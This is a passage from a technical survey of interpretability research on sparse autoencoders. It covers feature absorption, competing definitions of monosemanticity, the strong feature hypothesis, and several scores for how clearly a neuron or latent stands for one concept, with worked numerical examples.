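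The rare meaning is generally the important one when it will appear more often in use than in the scoring text, or when missing a single case could do serious harm. Both conditions often hold in safety work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post about the 2026 claims for neurons, testingthewaters (2026) points out that the original case for mechanistic interpretability was about unexpected behaviour that developers hadn't yet discovered. A dataset of typical text is likely to contain very little of that behaviour.

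### Training for sparsity can itself produce unclear units

SAEs are meant to separate concepts that are mixed together in single neurons, but the sparsity penalty that favours the right axes in the French example can also create latents with strange boundaries.

A mild form is feature splitting, in which one latent in a small SAE becomes two or more latents in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In one SAE they found two latents for the letter L, one for lower case and one for upper. This does little harm, since both latents are easy to recognise and a researcher can use them together.

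Feature absorption is worse. It arises when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $q$ the direction for whatever else is specific to "short". Suppose they are perpendicular and have length one. Most S-words then contribute $p$, and "short" contributes $p + q$. The SAE can represent "short" in two ways (the numbers are invented):

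| Latents in the dictionary | Active on "short" | Total strength | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| $p$ and $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both solutions reconstruct "short" and the other S-words perfectly, so both explain 100% of the variance. The second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training moves towards it. The "short" latent then absorbs part of the more general concept, and the S latent no longer has to fire on "short". The S latent now detects words that start with S, except "short".

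Chanin and colleagues found this in a released SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. To check whether the model used this contribution, the researchers prompted it for the first letter of "short" and switched off latents one at a time. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction before switching it off, the effect disappeared.

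Absorption also appeared in a toy setting with four known features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two features. This is good evidence that the hierarchy between the paired features caused the absorption.

A researcher who reads the strongest examples for latent 6510 will see only S-words and will probably conclude that it has one meaning. The S-words it misses, such as "short", are hard to guess. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main latent does not fire at all and a single other latent fires instead. Karvonen and colleagues later found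 that absorption is often partial, with the main latent firing weakly while others make up the difference. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* reports both complete and partial absorption in SAEs trained on visual data.

Since then researchers have tried to work out when a shared direction becomes the cheaper code. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its children, and uses "absorption" for the case where the SAE keeps the family direction and drops the children. Suppose $k$ children are active and each adds a part of size $\alpha$ to the family direction. Leaving them out raises the squared error by $k\alpha^2$, but one latent then does the work of $k$, which saves $(k-1)\lambda$ if each active latent costs $\lambda$. Dropping the children is therefore cheaper when the penalty exceeds

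$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Unlike the loss of "short", this one does lower the variance explained, but only slightly if the children differ little from the family direction.

That formula compares the losses of two ideal solutions, but training may reach neither. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, varying how many of the features formed parent-child pairs. Reconstruction was nearly perfect in every run, but no SAE recovered all 256 features, and none contained a latent that cleanly merged two of them, even when every feature belonged to a pair. A typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent, and on each input the SAEs activated at least ten times the proportion of latents that the true code would need.

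Doubling the training time for one group of runs made almost no difference. Plascencia used an SAE design without the usual improvements, so the result may not carry over to current designs. Still, the result shows that absorption is not the only way for an SAE to reconstruct well with the wrong latents.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a small SAE has too few latents, or can activate too few at once, to represent a family of concepts properly, and that parent concepts lost to splitting should return in a large enough SAE. For example, suppose the parent concept is pet and its children are dog and cat. With one latent available, the SAE learns a general pet direction. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for all pets. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately.

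They saw this pattern with words starting with "a". The table gives the share of words that the best latent for "a" caught, by the word's first two letters:

| SAE size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latents | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 latents | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 latents | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per text as the largest, so the main cause may have been too strict a limit on active latents. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. It fits less well with their finding that wider SAEs also absorb more, and with their doubt that adjusting size and sparsity could solve the problem. Unlike Chanin and colleagues, Peng and colleagues studied two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and they suggest testing the residual stream next.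 In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) change the design of the SAE instead. They build parent and child latents into the training and report that their SAEs learn such pairs much better than existing ones.

### What a high score does establish

A high score limits how much the readout can have missed. If the readout explains 98% of an output vector of length one, the remainder has a squared length of 0.02, so a further concept at right angles to the reconstruction can have a coefficient of at most 0.14. In the weather example, a score of 95% leaves a squared error of 500, which is enough for at most five missed tokens at strength 10 or twenty at strength 5. These limits apply only to the vector or text that the researcher scored. For that vector or text, the reconstruction is a good substitute for the original when squared error is the right measure of damage.

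A high score comes close to showing a single concept in only one situation, when a single dictionary entry accounts for the score. If one entry explains 98% of a neuron's output vector, the vector lies within about eight degrees of that entry's direction. If the entry stands for one concept, then the neuron's output very nearly does too. Showing that the entry stands for one concept requires a definition of "one concept" and evidence that doesn't come from the reconstruction.

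## What counts as one concept

Researchers call a component monosemantic when it stands for one concept, but they use the term in different ways. Some mean that the inputs that activate it are alike. Others mean that its output has one meaning, or that it plays one role in the computation.

### Inputs, outputs and roles

A hypothetical neuron fires on the sign-offs of letters and the last lines of computer programs. Whenever it fires, it adds a vector whose J-lens readout is a list of words for endings. Later layers use this vector to predict the token that ends the text, find the sender's name in a letter, and close any open brackets in a program.

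| Definition | What a researcher finds | Number of meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Sign-offs of letters, last lines of programs | 2 |
| Output | "The text is about to end" | 1 |
| Role | Ending the text, finding the sender's name, closing brackets | 3 |

The count that matters depends on what someone wants to do with the neuron. The input count matters if they want to use it as an alarm, the output count if they want to use it as a steering vector, and the role count if they plan to switch it off.

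The number of roles is debatable. A thermometer that controls both a boiler and a frost alarm still gives only one reading. By the same reasoning, the neuron carries one variable, "the text is about to end", which three later computations use.

Similar disagreements arise with real components. The "John" neuron has unrelated inputs but writes a single word. Ambiguous words such as "bank" pose the reverse problem, because the inputs look alike but have different meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 18–36% of the SAE latents active on ambiguous words track the form of a word rather than one of its meanings. The paper accepts that neurons of this kind probably do something useful, by representing the word before the model has determined which sense applies. Such a neuron would have one role even though its inputs have several dictionary meanings.

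Even when every input contains the same unambiguous word, it may be unclear which concept a component is responding to. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "Socrates" in the argument that all humans are mortal and Socrates is human. The token is a particular word, a person's name, the subject of a premise and a stand-in for a logical variable. A component that fires on it might be responding to any of these.

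Some definitions consider both what activates a neuron and what the neuron affects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and intervening on those activations changes the behaviour associated with each concept. The invented neuron meets this definition because switching it off would affect both letters and programs. If switching it off affected only letters, it would not count as polysemantic, however strongly it fired on programs. Researchers using this definition still have to decide how strong an activation must be and when two concepts are distinct.

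### Five criteria and the roles they play

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that much of the disagreement about monosemanticity comes from treating different kinds of criteria as rivals. It finds five criteria in current use. Researchers may call a unit monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, behaves in a way that a short description captures, plays a single causal role, or has no smaller parts.

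According to the paper, only two criteria are constitutive, meaning that they define what it is for a unit to be monosemantic. The unit must correspond to one variable that makes a causal difference to what the model computes, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation at the chosen grain, which is the level of detail at which things count as the same concept. The other criteria either supply inconclusive evidence or describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand.

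On this view, coherent inputs are most naturally treated as evidence of a single concept. Requiring them rules out neurons like the one that responded to both HTTP requests and Korean text. But people are good at finding what a set of examples has in common, and the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may leave out a rare or weak meaning.

Reliable detection is a stricter requirement because it also counts misses. The latent for words starting with S had coherent inputs, but it missed "short", so it was not a reliable detector of S-words. To apply this criterion, a researcher has to name the concept in advance, label examples of it and decide how many errors to tolerate. This is easy for first letters but much harder for a concept like sarcasm.

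Requiring a short description rules out components that people can describe only with a long list. However, the length of a description depends on the available vocabulary. For example, a neuron that tracks wind chill responds to low temperatures and to strong winds. The term "wind chill" describes it in two words, but someone who doesn't know the term may conclude that the neuron has two meanings. A model may well have concepts that nobody has named yet, so the lack of a short description is weak evidence that a component is mixed.

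How well defined a unit is within the network is a separate question from what it means to people. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) tests whether stability, a structural property, is related to monosemanticity, the property of having one meaning. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and sparse autoencoder (SAE), the rank correlation between the two was 0.71. That is a strong relationship, but some stable units could still have mixed meanings.

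#### One causally relevant variable

The first constitutive criterion rules out a component that merely correlates with a concept. It is hard to apply because several common tests do not show that the model uses the component in the relevant way. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) separates four findings: a variable is present, an attribution method credits it, changing it affects the output, and the model causally uses it. None of the first three establishes the fourth. For example, switching off a neuron that correlates with politeness might make a reply less polite only because the model needs that neuron to write fluent text of any kind.

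The computation may also have more than one good explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation of a behaviour. If two explanations with different variables fit equally well, a component could match a single variable in one and a mixture of variables in the other.

The criterion can also accept units that most people would call mixed. In Bricken and colleagues' toy model, for example, one neuron fires in both situation A and situation B. The model's computation contains one variable, "A or B", and the neuron represents exactly that variable. The model makes the same prediction in both situations, so splitting the neuron into an A part and a B part would not improve an explanation of the model's predictions. The neuron therefore arguably passes both constitutive criteria, although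 Bricken and colleagues presented it as an example of polysemanticity.

This result is reasonable for someone who wants to explain the toy model, because the model doesn't distinguish A from B, but it doesn't help someone who wants to detect A. A unit can be monosemantic in the ICML paper's sense and still be a poor detector of any concept people care about.

#### No benefit from splitting

The other constitutive criterion rules out the output vector that mixes chess and tax law equally, at least when later layers treat the two parts differently. It is more lenient than requiring that a unit have no smaller parts. A large enough SAE can split almost any unit into smaller parts, so that stricter requirement would leave very few monosemantic units.

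The lenient version requires a judgement about what counts as a better explanation. Suppose a neuron fires equally often on saloon cars, lorries and toy cars, at strengths of 10, 10 and 4. A single description that predicts the average, 8, has a mean squared error of 8. Treating toy cars separately reduces the error to zero. Separating saloon cars from lorries can't reduce it further, so the example supports at most a two-way split. But the weaker response might only mean that a toy car is a less typical vehicle, in which case the extra accuracy isn't evidence of a second concept.

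### Choosing the grain

Even if the neuron fired at 10 on all three kinds of object, the number of concepts would depend on the list that the researcher started with:

| Concepts on the list | Concepts that activate the neuron |
|---|---|
| Vehicle (including models), animal, building | 1 |
| Real vehicle, toy, animal, building | 2 |
| Saloon car, lorry, toy car, cat, dog, house | 3 |

The neuron is the same in every row. Zhang and Wang therefore define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. A claim that omits the level of detail is incomplete, just as calling a town "close" is incomplete unless you say whether you are walking or flying.

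How finely a researcher divides concepts also affects whether an SAE seems to have the right number of latents. Suppose an SAE has 3,000 latents. It could seem too small for a list of 5,000 concepts, because some latents must cover several concepts or some concepts must have no latent. It could seem too large for a list of 1,000 concepts, because if each useful latent stands for one concept, at least 2,000 latents must be duplicates or do nothing.

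A proposed concept has to cover the inputs on which the neuron fires and exclude those on which it doesn't, so choosing a broader concept won't make every neuron count as representing a single concept. If the InceptionV1 neuron that fired on cat faces and car fronts represents "physical object", it should also fire on chairs. Similarly, if the neuron in the table represents "vehicle", it should fire on buses, which the researcher may not have checked yet.

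Deciding how broad a concept can be after seeing the examples can bias the result. If an evaluator moves up from "saloon car" to "vehicle" to "manufactured object" until every example fits, very few neurons will seem to mix concepts, while repeatedly narrowing the concept will leave very few that seem to represent only one. Setting the breadth in advance, and using the same breadth for every component in a comparison, gives the evaluator much less freedom to do this.

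A comparison can be informative without a settled definition. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) notes that judgements of monosemanticity depend on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and how finely concepts are divided, and it does not give the term a fixed formal definition. Instead, it tests the prediction that neurons with counterparts in other models become more selective than other neurons as models grow. An error that affects both groups equally would have little effect on that comparison.

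### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) doubts the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that it always makes sense to ask for a unit's one meaning. Smith wrote the essay while working on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, partly on SAEs.

The essay distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, which Smith considers well supported, networks represent some or many features as directions. In the strong version, they represent all or nearly all features this way. Much work on SAEs also relies on the assumption that people can understand each direction in isolation. If the strong version and this assumption are both true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. Some researchers have hoped to make models safe by compiling such a catalogue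 and checking every entry.

One objection is that the world may not be divided into simple concepts. The idea of a simple concept doesn't determine whether "dog" or "greyhound" should have its own unit. A larger SAE may also just learn more combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one could learn nine, one for each coloured shape. The nine latents would be more specific, but they would hide the fact that the model handles colour and shape separately.

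Another objection is that some units may have a clear role but not represent anything in the text. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't describe anything in the program's input or output. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate such a unit might call it uninterpretable or polysemantic, even though it represents exactly one variable.

A unit's role may also depend on where in the computation one looks. In small Pythia models, Smith found SAE latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when the model processed relative clauses. But for many of these latents, the examples that activated them most across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. Smith concludes that such examples aren't enough to determine what a latent does in a particular computation.

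The most far-reaching objection is that a model's behaviour can reflect something that no unit represents. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favours it, and there may be no part of the program that represents this reason. Bacteria similarly behave in ways that help them reproduce without representing reproduction as a goal. If a language model had a goal without representing it, a catalogue of its units could omit that goal even if every unit had exactly one meaning.

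In a later review of the essay, Smith considers one argument probably fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. The argument is that if a model understands a concept by activating a unit for it, someone still has to explain how the unit understands the concept. This is a strong argument against treating a catalogue of such units as a full explanation, but a weaker one against the claim that a particular unit has one meaning. A smoke alarm can signal only smoke, for example, even though knowing this doesn't explain how it detects smoke.

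### Mixed neurons without superposition

Finding a mixed neuron doesn't establish that superposition caused it. Neurons can become mixed in other ways, as Bricken and colleagues showed with models in which only one neuron is active at a time.

The simplest case is a change of axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons, French text activates them at strengths (2, 1), and legal language activates them at (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there are only as many concepts as neurons. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the activations, two sums separate the concepts perfectly:

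$$\text{French} = \frac{2n_1 - n_2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{legal} = \frac{2n_2 - n_1}{3}$$

Here a researcher needs better axes and has no use for a larger dictionary.

A concept can also need more than one dimension. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, and a neuron measures how far a point lies in Monday's direction, treating negative results as zero. Its activation is 1 for Monday and about 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday. These responses all come from one circular variable in a two-dimensional space, although the neuron looks like a mixture of three days.

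Networks could also use codes in which single neurons mean very little on their own. Three on-off neurons can distinguish eight items if each item has its own pattern, such as on-off-on. Each neuron then fires for four of the eight items, which may have nothing in common. Only the full pattern identifies an item, so a single neuron may not correspond to any concept.

These cases are constructed, and superposition may still account for much of the mixing in real models. But different causes of mixing call for different remedies, so it matters which one applies.

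### Features that don't form one dictionary

Even a model whose features are all single numbers, each readable along its own direction, may not fit into one dictionary. Lucius Bushnaq, who proposed converting loss into training compute, gives a counterexample with a thousand animals and fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. The model represents all of them in the same fifty-dimensional space, and each animal's direction is a particular combination of attributes. Any activation vector $x$ in this space then has two complete descriptions:

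$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} s_i\, d_i \qquad\qquad x = \sum_{j=1}^{50} t_j\, e_j$$

The first sum uses animal directions $d_i$ with strengths $s_i$, and the second uses attribute directions $e_j$ with strengths $t_j$. Each sum equals $x$, so a dictionary that included both sets at full strength would give $2x$. Halving every strength would bring the total back to $x$, but the strengths would no longer be the ones the model uses.

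Both sets of features matter in this model because different circuits (groups of connected components that do a particular job) read different directions. One circuit looks up facts about elephants, and another uses furriness to predict whether someone with allergies will have trouble. The elephant circuit has fifty connections instead of one if a researcher describes everything in terms of attributes, and the furriness circuit has up to a thousand if the researcher uses only animals.

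Other researchers replied that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes, and that it couldn't, for instance, distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Bushnaq answered that the elephant direction is still special because particular circuits read it, and that an explanation without that direction would be hard to follow. He guesses that real models often work this way, but the example is not evidence that they do.

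If Bushnaq is right, anyone applying the ICML paper's splitting criterion would have to state which part of the computation the explanation is for, as well as how fine-grained the explanation is. Splitting "elephant" into attributes improves the explanation of the allergy circuit but worsens the explanation of the elephant-facts circuit. Bushnaq suggests finding the circuits first and then identifying the directions they use.

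### One meaning as an approximation

Despite these objections, people can still assume that each unit has one meaning, as long as they treat this as an approximation. Smith makes this reply in the later review, noting that people still find SAEs valuable for exploration and debugging. On this view, SAE latents are convenient summaries, which people can use without believing that they are the model's true variables.

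How good the approximation must be depends on the task. Smith's essay distinguishes looking for examples from giving exhaustive guarantees. A researcher who wants to find one case where a model represents something worrying can start from a latent that only roughly stands for one concept, then check the case by experiment. But someone who wants to certify a model by checking a catalogue of its latents needs every dangerous concept to have a latent, and no latent with a harmless label to have a second, dangerous meaning.

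## Measuring clarity from what makes a component fire

If a component has a second meaning, some of the inputs that make it fire should look out of place among the rest. Some tests compute a score from the inputs alone, while others check how well a written description predicts when the component fires. Neither kind measures the component's output, so both would count the "John" neuron as mixed despite its single output.

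### Comparing the inputs with one another

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measure how similar the images that activate a component are to each other. They record the component's activation on each image in a large set and rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate network, the encoder, turns each image into a vector. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

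The MonoSemanticity Score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two rescaled activations $\tilde a$:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A component that fires on few images would then always score close to zero. The paper reports scores of up to 1.00 and its text describes the score as a weighted average, so its results presumably come from the weighted average.

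Suppose a latent fires on three images and is silent on the rest of a large set. Two of the images show parrots, with activations of 10 and 8, and the third shows a ruler, with an activation of 5. The rescaled activations are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Every pair that includes a silent image has a weight of zero, so only three pairs count (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
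|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot 1 and parrot 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Parrot 1 and ruler | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Parrot 2 and ruler | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.70 | | 0.81 |

The score is 0.81/1.70, or 0.48. If the latent fired on the ruler at strength 1 instead of 5, the score would rise to 0.75.

A rare second meaning lowers the score only a little, as it does with variance explained. Suppose a component fires equally strongly on 95 images of concept A and 5 of concept B. Two images have a similarity of 0.9 if they show the same concept and 0.1 if they don't. About 90% of image pairs show the same concept, so the score is 0.82, compared with 0.90 for A alone. A component that stands for one slightly broader concept could also score 0.82.

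Pach and colleagues tested SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. When the encoder was DINOv2, a network trained only on images, the latents' average score ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, depending on the layer and the SAE, and the best latents scored 1.00. The individual entries of CLIP's vectors averaged 0.01. The researchers call these entries neurons, but they are not MLP neurons, so the comparison doesn't show how MLP neurons would score.

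The entries' low scores may also have little to do with their meanings. The best and worst entries both score 0.01. An entry that takes positive and negative values has an intermediate rescaled activation on most images, so nearly every pair gets some weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of any two images. SAE latents avoid this because they are inactive on most images.

The study also offers a direct comparison with variance explained. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs that differed in how many latents could be active per image:

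| Active latents allowed | Variance explained | Average MonoSemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

The SAEs that reconstructed the activations best had the least coherent latents, so choosing among these four by variance explained would mean picking the least clear one, at least by this score.

To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two components and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs judged by 71 people, the majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and at least 93% when they differed by more than 0.5. This supports the score as a measure of how similar images look, but people saw only the strongest examples, so the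 study couldn't test whether the score captures meanings that appear at weaker activations.

The score also tends to be higher for narrower concepts. In an SAE trained on photographs of plants and animals, with latents grouped from coarse to fine, the average score rose from 0.06 in the coarsest group to 0.24 in the finest. A latent for birds and a latent for parrots might each stand for one concept, but the parrot latent would usually score higher. Comparing scores is therefore fair only between components whose concepts are similarly broad.

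### The encoder's effect on the score

The three-image example used an encoder that gives unrelated images a similarity of 0.1. If another encoder gave them 0.5 and gave the two parrots 0.95, the same latent would score 0.71 instead of 0.48.

Real encoders differ by about this much. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports the average cosine similarity between images for three encoders: 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model that combines images and text), and 0.07 for DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2). CLIP's vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images have similar vectors. MonoSemanticity Scores followed the same order, with CLIP always highest and DINOv3 lowest.

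A score of 0.5 is therefore unremarkable with CLIP as the encoder but impressive with DINOv3. In Pach and colleagues' own results, switching the encoder from DINOv2 to a version of CLIP raised the average score for the entries of the model's vectors from 0.01 to 0.48, although the entries hadn't changed.

Rankings made with a single encoder are more trustworthy. SAE latents scored higher than the vector entries with both encoders, and the two versions of the score matched human judgments about equally often. Comparisons are most likely to mislead when the figures come from different papers or when each model is scored with its own encoder. Reporting the average similarity of random pairs next to the score would show readers how much of the score comes from the encoder.

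### Comparing the latents that fire together

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no encoder. They treat each image as a set of active latents, counting a latent as active when its activation is above its average on the training data. If $B_n$ and $B_m$ are the sets for two images, their overlap is

$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + |B_n \setminus B_m| + |B_m \setminus B_n|}$$

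The overlap between two images is the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on at least one. A latent's score is the average overlap across pairs of images on which it is active, estimated from up to 1,000 random pairs. It is called the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described similarity in terms of shared and distinctive features.

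A latent for birds' wings should often fire alongside latents for beaks and feathers. If one photograph activates wing, beak and feather latents and another activates the same three plus one for sky, the overlap between the two sets is 3/4. A latent that responds to both wings and cutlery would fire alongside a much more varied set of latents.

However, a latent for a single concept can also fire alongside different latents in different images. Suppose a latent for red fires on a fire engine, together with latents for wheels and ladders, and on a strawberry, together with latents for fruit and seeds. The overlap is only 1/5, although the latent has one clear meaning. The score therefore suits objects with a typical setting better than colours, punctuation or grammatical roles. It can also be misleadingly high, for instance if many latents simply fire together. Filus and Pokuciński suggest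 also checking how much the activating images vary to guard against this.

They computed both scores for 54 SAEs trained on the three models. With DINOv3, the correlation between the two scores across individual latents was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. With CLIP, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. This pattern would make sense if CLIP's crowded vectors distort the older score, but it doesn't prove that the newer score is right where the two disagree.

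A second experiment tested whether the scores predict anything useful. Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on each SAE's latents, set the latents that mattered most for a class to zero, and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. They expected larger drops in SAEs whose latents had clearer meanings. After removing four latents, the correlation between an SAE's average score and the drop was:

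| Model | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The Tversky score did better only for CLIP. Each correlation comes from just 18 SAEs. The SAEs with fewer active latents tended to have both higher Tversky scores and larger drops when few latents were removed, so sparsity may explain part of the relationship.

### Separating labelled concepts

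When researchers have labelled inputs, they can ask how differently a component responds to each label. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, do this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far several probability distributions differ. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a component's activations on texts about concept $i$, and let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions. With $H$ for entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, the concept separability score is

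$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the component responds identically to every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all.

The quantity in the numerator equals the information, in bits, that the activation gives about which concept a text belongs to, when all concepts are equally common. This isn't the same as having one meaning, as four invented components show. Each responds to a given news topic at a fixed strength, and silence counts as an activation of zero:

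| Component | World | Sport | Business | Science | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same response to everything | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sport only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Sport and business | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.71 |
| A different strength for each topic | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

The formula ranks the component that mixes sport and business above the one that detects sport alone. Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this for components that fire for only one concept by assigning them a score of 1. But this exception doesn't cover a sport detector that also fires a few times on other topics.

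They deliberately give high scores to components like the one in the last row, because they think a component that fires for several concepts may still count as monosemantic if each concept produces clearly distinct activations. This is reasonable for someone who reads the exact activation, since a value of 6 always indicates the concept "business". It is less helpful for someone who checks only whether the component fires, or who switches it off entirely.

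The score also covers only the labelled concepts, so a component that detects commas perfectly would score close to zero if commas were equally common in all four topics.

Fereidouni and colleagues applied the score to Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, using five datasets labelled for parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories. In Gemma, the entries of the model's own hidden vectors, which as with CLIP aren't MLP neurons, had average scores between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on the dataset. SAE latents had higher averages, between 0.43 and 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and between 0.45 and 0.71 for one with about 65,000.

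A cruder count gave a similar result. For each part of speech, Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 components with the highest average activation. About 38% of the top entries in the model's own vectors were common to all four parts of speech. In the smaller SAE, about 18% of the top latents were, so many of its strongest latents were still not specific to one part of speech.

Higher separability went along with more precise removal of concepts, where precision is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. The correlation was 0.77 when the researchers dampened activations typical of the target concept and 0.66 when they switched components off completely. This difference fits what the score measures, because partial dampening can make use of different activation levels. However, the correlations pool SAEs with the original models, and SAEs did better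 on both measures under partial dampening. The correlations may therefore reflect the difference between the two groups more than differences within each.

### Asking people to recognise the pattern

Automated scores partly substitute for human judgement. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested that judgement directly in three online experiments, analysing responses from the 392 of 481 recruited participants who completed the study successfully.

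Each trial showed nine images that strongly activated a component, nine that activated it weakly, and two new images. Participants chose which new image shared a pattern with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time.

The components came from two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Half were neurons and half were matching directions from a dictionary learned with non-negative matrix factorisation. Much like an SAE, this method rebuilds activations as sums of directions, but it allows no negative numbers.

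Participants can sometimes choose the right image without recognizing what the component detects, a problem Colin and colleagues call a semantic confound. Suppose a neuron detects fish scales. If the strongly activating images show fish and the contrasting images all show dogs, a participant can choose the new image with a fish in it without noticing the scales. In the second and third experiments, the researchers therefore looked for contrasting images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, moving to broader categories when they couldn't find enough. They excluded the one component for which this failed. After looking through the trials, they judged that the control had only partly worked.

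| Experiment | Network | Categories matched | Correct for neurons | Correct for dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| 2 | ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| 3 | VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary directions did better every time, and their advantage grew in later layers. Correct guesses make the gap look smaller than it is. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, an accuracy of 76.2% means they recognised it in about 52% of trials, and 85.1% means about 70%.

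The comparison between the two networks also depended on which components were tested. Their neurons were about equally interpretable, but ResNet50's dictionary directions were more interpretable than the other network's.

Colin and colleagues fitted each dictionary to the 300 images that most strongly activated the matching neuron, so the result may not carry over to a dictionary for a whole layer. A more basic problem is that people can pass the test even when a component responds to unrelated things. If the nine images show five cats and four cars, and one of the new images shows a car, most people will choose correctly. High accuracy shows that people can recognise what activates the component, but the component may respond to more than one concept.

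### Predicting activations from a description

A written description allows a stricter test, because a reader can use it to predict how the component responds to inputs that the description's author hasn't seen. In a simulation test, the reader, who may be a person or a language model, predicts the component's activation on each token of a passage. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In a detection test, the reader only predicts which passages make the component fire.

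*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied simulation to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from the five passages that activated it most strongly, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). It then used the description to simulate the neuron's activations. Cammarata, who had the initial idea of using GPT-4 for this, argued in 2026 that most neurons are legible.

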